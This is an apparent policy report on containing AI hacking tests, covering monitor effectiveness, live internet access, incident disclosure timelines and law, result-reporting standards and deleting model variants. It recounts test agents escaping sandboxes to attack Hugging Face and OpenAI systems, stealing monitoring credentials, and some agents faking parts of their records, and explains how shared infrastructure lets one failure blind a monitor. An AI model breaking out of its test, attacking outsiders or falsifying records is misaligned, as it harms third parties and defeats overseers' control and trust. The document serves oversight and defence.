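The tiers rank the damage a model could do by itself during the test, not the damage a thief could do with it afterwards. A helpful-only model with expert knowledge of virology might stay in tier 1 for as long as it exists and still need the company's strongest protection for its weights.

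Tier 4 excludes helpful-only models because nobody has published a comparison of how they and ordinary models behave when a hacking test goes wrong. A company could make that comparison offline first. Without helpful-only models, some results may understate what an attacker with stolen weights could do, but including them before making the comparison would mean learning how they behave on other people's computers.

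A test should move up a tier as soon as someone adds a tool or connection that belongs in the higher tier, and move back down only after someone has checked that the tool or connection is gone. Skipping that check would repeat the mistake a CDC lab made in 2014, when it sent anthrax samples to lower-containment labs without adequately confirming that the bacteria were dead.

### Six harmful runs in 141,006

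The count from Anthropic's first search allows a rough calculation of how much a monitor might help:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 1 / 23,500 ≈ 43 per million

Suppose that a monitor stopped 95% of the harmful runs in time, and that its failures had nothing to do with the failures that let the model out:

43 × (1 − 0.95) ≈ 2 per million

In a test of 10,000 runs, one extra layer would reduce the expected number of harmful runs from about 0.43 to about 0.02, but both numbers in the calculation are doubtful.

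The first figure may not apply to other tests. Four of the six harmful runs came from a single scenario, in which a fictional company shared its name with a real web address. If Irregular had chosen another name, the count might have been two, or 14 per million. The search also missed an incident from January. More importantly, most of Anthropic's test environments had no internet connection, so many of the 141,006 runs probably had little chance of harming an outsider. At AISI, where every run had internet access, 10 of the 122 runs involved unsanctioned actions, or about 82,000 per million. That rate is about 1,900 times as high as Anthropic's, though the two don't measure quite the same thing, because AISI included failed attempts and Anthropic counted break-ins. The same 95% monitor would have left about one bad run in every 240 runs at AISI.

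Run length also matters. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure. It also reports that they usually came late, often after hundreds of turns. Newer models can work for longer, so an incident rate per run measured in shorter tests would be too low for their longer runs.

The 95% figure is an assumption, and there is little evidence for a better estimate. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood effectiveness and limits. The figure may also get worse over time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

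The assumption that the layers fail separately is the weakest part of the calculation. At OpenAI, many runs depended on one software server. When one agent found a flaw in it, the others could use it too, so the separate sandboxes were not independent barriers. Agents that later attacked OpenAI's internal systems also obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool. A monitor that shares a network or credentials with the test can fail for the same reason as the sandbox. If the testers wrongly think that the environment is closed and tell the monitor so, the monitor may also mistake real websites for simulated ones, as the model did.

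Suppose that in 10% of harmful runs, whatever let the model out also disabled or misled the monitor, and that the monitor still caught 95% of the rest:

43 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 6 per million

About three times as many harmful runs now get through. In this example, even a perfect monitor for the other 90% would leave about four per million. A company in that position would gain more from separating the two layers than from improving the monitor. OpenAI drew the same lesson from July. It plans to use several overlapping but independent controls, and is also adding alarms that trigger when something touches a decoy.

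### Does a realistic test need the real internet?

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that some tests need internet access. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) quotes him as saying that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Real attackers use the internet to research their targets, download tools and find leaked passwords. A model tested offline might fail a task that it would complete for a criminal who gave it internet access, and the developer might then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. Irregular accepts that internet access can let models escape the test, and wants that access controlled.

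Security researchers have kept dangerous software off the internet for a generation so that it can't damage anything outside its sandbox. The Next Web describes Lahav's proposal as a reversal of that practice, and points out that Irregular has a stake in the matter because its own misconfigurations caused several of the incidents. That is a reason to look for support elsewhere, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. AISI, which has no commercial interest in the answer, had connected its tests to the internet for the same reason. Irregular itself has since become more cautious, cutting off internet access entirely for the models it tests, according to Semafor.

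Accidental internet connections are a poor reason to connect models deliberately during tests. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks it is too late to go back, because companies are already testing models on the internet, whether they mean to or not. But the companies whose systems the models attacked had not agreed to take part, and at least two hadn't noticed the attacks. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, suspects there are other victims nobody knows about.

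The three sets of rules differ in how far they accommodate Lahav's view. OpenAI uses technical controls to keep its high-risk tests off the live internet. Anthropic allows exceptions for partners after assessing with them whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its scope. AISI used to allow internet access in this kind of test but now requires testers to justify it each time. It admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had tightened its controls on internet access and could resume most of its evaluations.

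Testers can get much of the realism Lahav wants without a live connection. They can install the tools an agent needs beforehand and let it search a stored copy of websites with relevant documentation. If the attack depends on a public service, such as a software library or an email provider, testers can build an imitation. They can also put their own servers on the real internet and let the agent reach only those. However, stored pages go out of date, imitations have gaps, and a model that notices these flaws may behave differently. Building a convincing imitation also takes more work than opening a connection.

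A live internet connection can also make a test less accurate. Testers may open one to avoid underestimating a model, but a model that finds a published solution online will get credit for an ability it may not have. OpenAI's agents reached the internet and searched for material about the test.

Live internet access is easiest to justify when testing whether a model can run a whole campaign, from choosing a victim to covering its tracks, because so much of that depends on unpredictable systems and people. This test is also the most likely to hurt someone, so a developer could first run the campaign offline and then against its own servers. If the model succeeds in either setting, the developer already knows enough to require strong safeguards, and a live test would add little. If it fails in both, a live test might still be worth running, but only if the developer would release the model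 with weaker safeguards after a third failure.

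## Reporting incidents, publishing results and deleting the model

Even a well-contained test can go wrong, and when it does, people outside the company need to know. In 2026, testers usually told the victims and the public within about a week of discovering an attack. Most of the longer delays occurred because nobody had noticed the attack.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
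|---|---|---|---|
| Attack began | July 11 | April, for the earliest of the three incidents it reported in July | July 25 |
| Tester learned its models were responsible | July 20 | July 24 | July 28 |
| Tests stopped | July 19–20 | July 23 | July 28 |
| Victims told | July 20 | July 27 for two of the three organisations | By August 4 |
| Public disclosure | July 21 | July 30 | August 4 |

OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly one day after connecting its models to the attack, Anthropic after six days and AISI after seven. The time before discovery varied much more, from three days at AISI to about three months at Anthropic. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August.

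The nine days at OpenAI hurt Hugging Face. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still didn't know whose model had attacked it. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later, the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen passwords.

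OpenAI had an earlier chance to warn Hugging Face. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. That day, agents also used Hugging Face users' exposed access tokens to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack. But if OpenAI had recognised the problem and reported it, Hugging Face might have searched for other exposed tokens. Six weeks later, agents found 14 such tokens in a public dataset and used them to begin the attack.

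OpenAI reported the software flaw much faster. It told JFrog, which makes the server software, on July 6, the day after it discovered that agents had taken over its software server. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting flaws to the vendor, but they had no comparable routine for reporting that a test agent had used strangers' accounts.

### What the law requires

It is partly unsettled whether these laws cover internal tests, but their deadlines can still be compared with the 2026 timelines.

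| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving its model | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
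| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the voluntary code sets the deadlines in days, counted from when the company learns its model was involved. The attack on Hugging Face probably counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI's first report to the European Commission's AI Office would have been due by July 25. Anthropic's would have been due by July 29, the day before the company's public disclosure.

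SB 53 defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the 2026 test incidents is known to have come close to meeting this definition.

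The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes tests designed to produce such deception, but deception in other internal tests can count. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, and some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their records during it. OpenAI might have had a duty to report this, depending on how a regulator judged the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal its actions, so Anthropic's incidents probably didn't qualify.

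New York's shorter deadline won't help much if its definition is as narrow as California's. A proposed federal law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to report only events that occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for passing it, but its reporting requirement would not have covered that attack.

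A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also does not make companies discover incidents sooner. It may even discourage them from searching, because a company that never reviews its transcripts has nothing to report. Requiring developers to monitor hacking tests and keep the logs would have done more to shorten Anthropic's three-month delay. Greg Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, asked Anthropic whether anyone had kept network logs of the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. He complained in September that the company had not answered or fully explained its rules for escalating incidents and reporting them to victims and the government.

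### Reporting a failure before anyone is hurt

Biologists have to report some containment failures even if nobody gets ill. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must immediately notify the CDC or the Department of Agriculture if it loses a listed pathogen or releases one outside its primary containment, such as a safety cabinet. It must also submit a full written report within seven days. NIH's rules for genetic engineering experiments also require immediate reports of possible exposures in high-containment laboratories.

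A similar rule for AI would cover any test agent that reached an unauthorized network. OpenAI would have had to report the internet access in May and the takeover of its software server in June, both before the attack on Hugging Face. The rule would be easier to apply than SB 53's, because staff can check whether an agent crossed a boundary without first estimating the risk of catastrophe. It would not have covered AISI's agents, which had permission to use the internet, so it would also need to include actions outside the approved scope.

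Such reports depend on staff admitting mistakes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation and healthcare, where reporting systems collect near misses as well as accidents. In American aviation, pilots and others can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before the reports enter the database. According to the newsletter TinyFish, the system has received more than one million reports partly because people who file them are given protection from penalties. That protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

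A coalition of more than 120 organisations has proposed SAFE, a similar scheme for AI agents. Companies would preserve prompts, tool use and other evidence, tell the people affected and publish findings without names. But TinyFish points out that the proposal has no equivalent of NASA to hold the data and no legal immunity for people who report incidents.

The fear of discouraging disclosure already affects outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about making companies less willing to invite outsiders after an incident, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Anthropic adopted a no-blame approach to its own incidents, fixing the faults as if it alone were responsible.

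Protection from blame makes sense for an employee who reports a near miss, such as the on-call staff who let OpenAI's June run continue. It is harder to justify for a company whose model has broken into someone else's systems, because the victims need to know who did it and may want compensation. American air accident investigations offer a compromise. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence, and the law bars people from using its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue using other evidence.

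Two writers, Arnold and Llerena, have called for a similar federal body for AI, Common Dreams reports. They note that the people who examined the Hugging Face attack apparently did so only with OpenAI's consent. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes going further for the most extreme threats. A government agency would investigate the cause, with some access to the model's internals, and could then order all relevant developers to improve their security. That power would have been useful after the first incident at Irregular, because several developers used the same supplier.

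Without such a body, developers learn mainly from one another's announcements. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so publishing quickly can help other companies find attacks they have missed. Public databases are a poor substitute. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), says Anthropic's incidents occurred between April and July because Anthropic had not yet disclosed the one in January.

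### What a reader needs to judge a test

Companies also publish results from tests that go as planned, but often with too little detail to interpret them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting results from chemical and biological benchmarks, which are tests with a fixed set of questions. They developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

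STREAM requires a report to identify the exact model version and which safeguards were active. The report must also give the number and type of questions, the grading method, the techniques used to get the model's best performance, and the uncertainty in the scores. If the company compared the model with people, the report should describe those people and how they took the test. If not, it should explain why and offer another comparison.

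The report should also state which results would show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability, and whether the company decided this before the test. For the decision to release the model, the company should disclose how long staff had to interpret the results and any notable disagreement about what they meant. Readers would judge a reassuring conclusion differently if they knew that staff had two days to reach it and that one expert objected.

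In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (October 2025) compared three reports from that spring with the standard. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

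Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report included an example question, a full account of how testers had elicited the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have disproved its conclusions. Reporting on individual tests was less complete than these totals suggest. The best-reported test in the Gemini report at least partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for the best in OpenAI's report and 11 of 23 for the best in Anthropic's.

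A missing detail can change the meaning of a score. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model chose one answer. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hidden progress because both models were near the highest score it could usefully measure.

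The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other studies, Gemini did better than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, readers of the report alone might not have realised that Gemini performed at an expert level.

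STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote these reports, so the gaps don't show that the companies ignored it. All three models are old now. The standard assesses reporting, so a badly designed test could meet every criterion if the company described it fully. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, which matter most for helpful-only models.

### What to publish and what to withhold

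Under the same principles, the company in the invented uplift trial could publish enough for readers to judge the result, but give the dangerous details only to an outside reviewer.

| | Publish | Show only to an outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Helpful-only, filters off, and the share of requests it still refused | Full settings and a fingerprint of the weights file |
| Elicitation | Time allowed, tools, and participants' training in using the model | The prompts that drew out the most dangerous answers |
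| Comparison group | How the company recruited the 16 people in each group, and what help each group had | Individual plans and chats |
| Threshold | The 15-point gain that would change the filters, chosen before the trial | The steps at which the model helped most |

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a reviewer, perhaps a government AI institute, examine details that could help an attacker and provide a statement for the public report. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) did not have this option in the H5N1 dispute.

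Companies also withhold information for other reasons, and readers should know which reason applies. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property. Anthropic initially held back most transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, but released the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software. A victim may no longer need this protection once it has fixed its systems, so a company could review such redactions after a few months.

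Published results sometimes need correcting too. Anthropic has changed both its February risk rating and its July explanation of the attacks. It now plans to regularly publish findings about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

### Forgotten vials and the last smallpox stocks

When smallpox was declared eradicated in 1980, laboratories still held samples of the virus, and it wasn't settled what to do with them. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer named Janet Parker had caught smallpox at the University of Birmingham in England and died. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two official collections, now at the CDC in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian institute in Siberia.

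On July 1, 2014, an employee found old vials in a storage room on NIH's campus in Maryland. Six contained smallpox virus, and tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. The vials appeared to date from the 1950s. The laboratory had moved from NIH to the Food and Drug Administration in 1972, and neither agency knew that it had the virus. The CDC destroyed the vials in 2015.

AI companies can lose track of models when a project changes hands, and locks and background checks can't protect a model that nobody knows exists. OpenAI found another running copy from its research model's family six days after staff had reported that all the copies were shut down.

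Everyone knows where the official stocks are, but governments still can't agree to destroy them. A World Health Organization committee proposed destroying them by the end of 1993. The World Health Assembly, in which the organisation's member countries vote, later chose a date in June 1999 for their destruction, then postponed it to no later than 2002. In 2002 it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for further research without setting a new date.

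Supporters of keeping the stocks argued that researchers needed live virus to develop antiviral drugs and better vaccines. Opponents answered that much of this work was complete or could use related viruses, and that an accident or theft could bring the disease back. The research did produce useful results, but whenever one project ended, someone wanted to do others. An expiry date for an AI model could fail in the same way if "further research" is enough to extend it.

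### When to keep a variant

A company that keeps a variant for another test, or to compare it with a newer model, should name the test and set a date for it.

The best reason to keep a model is that it was involved in an incident. Anthropic changed its explanation of the Mythos 5 attack partly because it could replay the run with the same model. If Anthropic had deleted its models after the July report, it could not have done this, and a newly trained copy might have behaved differently.

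OpenAI kept the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, but deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. According to its technical report, the company also moved this family of models to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. This is a sensible way to preserve evidence, although it is more useful if independent investigators can also query the model. OpenAI hasn't said in these accounts how long it will keep the models. In his September letter, Casar asked what had happened to the internal research model involved in one of Anthropic's incidents.

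These were responses to particular incidents, not general retention rules. Anthropic's August 2026 rules for testing partners don't cover how long anyone may keep a variant. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to keep incident records for at least five years, but that requirement doesn't apply to the model itself.

### An inventory entry for each variant

A company could prevent most forgotten copies by refusing to run a variant that has no inventory entry. For the invented uplift trial, the entry might look like this:

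| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of biology testing, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | The approved uplift trial only |
| Location | One encrypted copy in the company's most secure storage, plus any backups |
| Users | 16 participants through a chat window; named engineers who can start and stop the service |
| Expiry date | Eight weeks after approval |
| Proof of deletion | A record that the keys are gone, the results of a search for other copies, and the signature of someone outside the test team |

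If the owner leaves, the company should have to name another before the model can run again. On the expiry date, software should shut off access and start deleting the model. An extension would need a new approval for a specific task. An open incident investigation would stop the deletion but not restore ordinary access.

Proving deletion is difficult because the company has to show that no copy remains anywhere. Encrypting every stored copy with the same key makes this easier, because destroying the key makes them all unreadable, including old backups. But destroying the key doesn't affect a copy that someone decrypted and saved on a test machine, so the company must also search for files that match the model's fingerprint and check the logs for anyone who exported it. Even then, it can have strong evidence of deletion but not certainty.

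The entry should also cover the materials used to make the variant. Developers can store some changes to a model as an *adapter*, a small file that alters the model's behaviour when loaded with the ordinary weights. Even if the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, a thief could copy a one-gigabyte adapter in about 13 minutes. The adapter is useless without the ordinary weights, but an employee who can already run those weights may need nothing else.

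### When someone can remake the model

In 2018, Canadian researchers reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought commercially. The project cost about $100,000. Destroying the last smallpox stocks would therefore no longer guarantee that nobody could obtain the virus again, though it would still remove the risk of an accident or theft at the two laboratories that hold them.

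Deleting a helpful-only model gives even less of a guarantee, because the company usually keeps the ordinary weights and can retrain them into another helpful-only model at modest cost, as can a skilled thief who steals them. Deletion mainly protects against people who could find and use a finished copy but couldn't make one, such as an employee with access to a shared folder but no permission to train models. It also prevents staff from accidentally running the model in the wrong place.

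The company also has less reason to keep the model when it is cheap to remake, unless an investigation needs that exact one. After deleting the model, the company should keep the test results and store the training materials securely.
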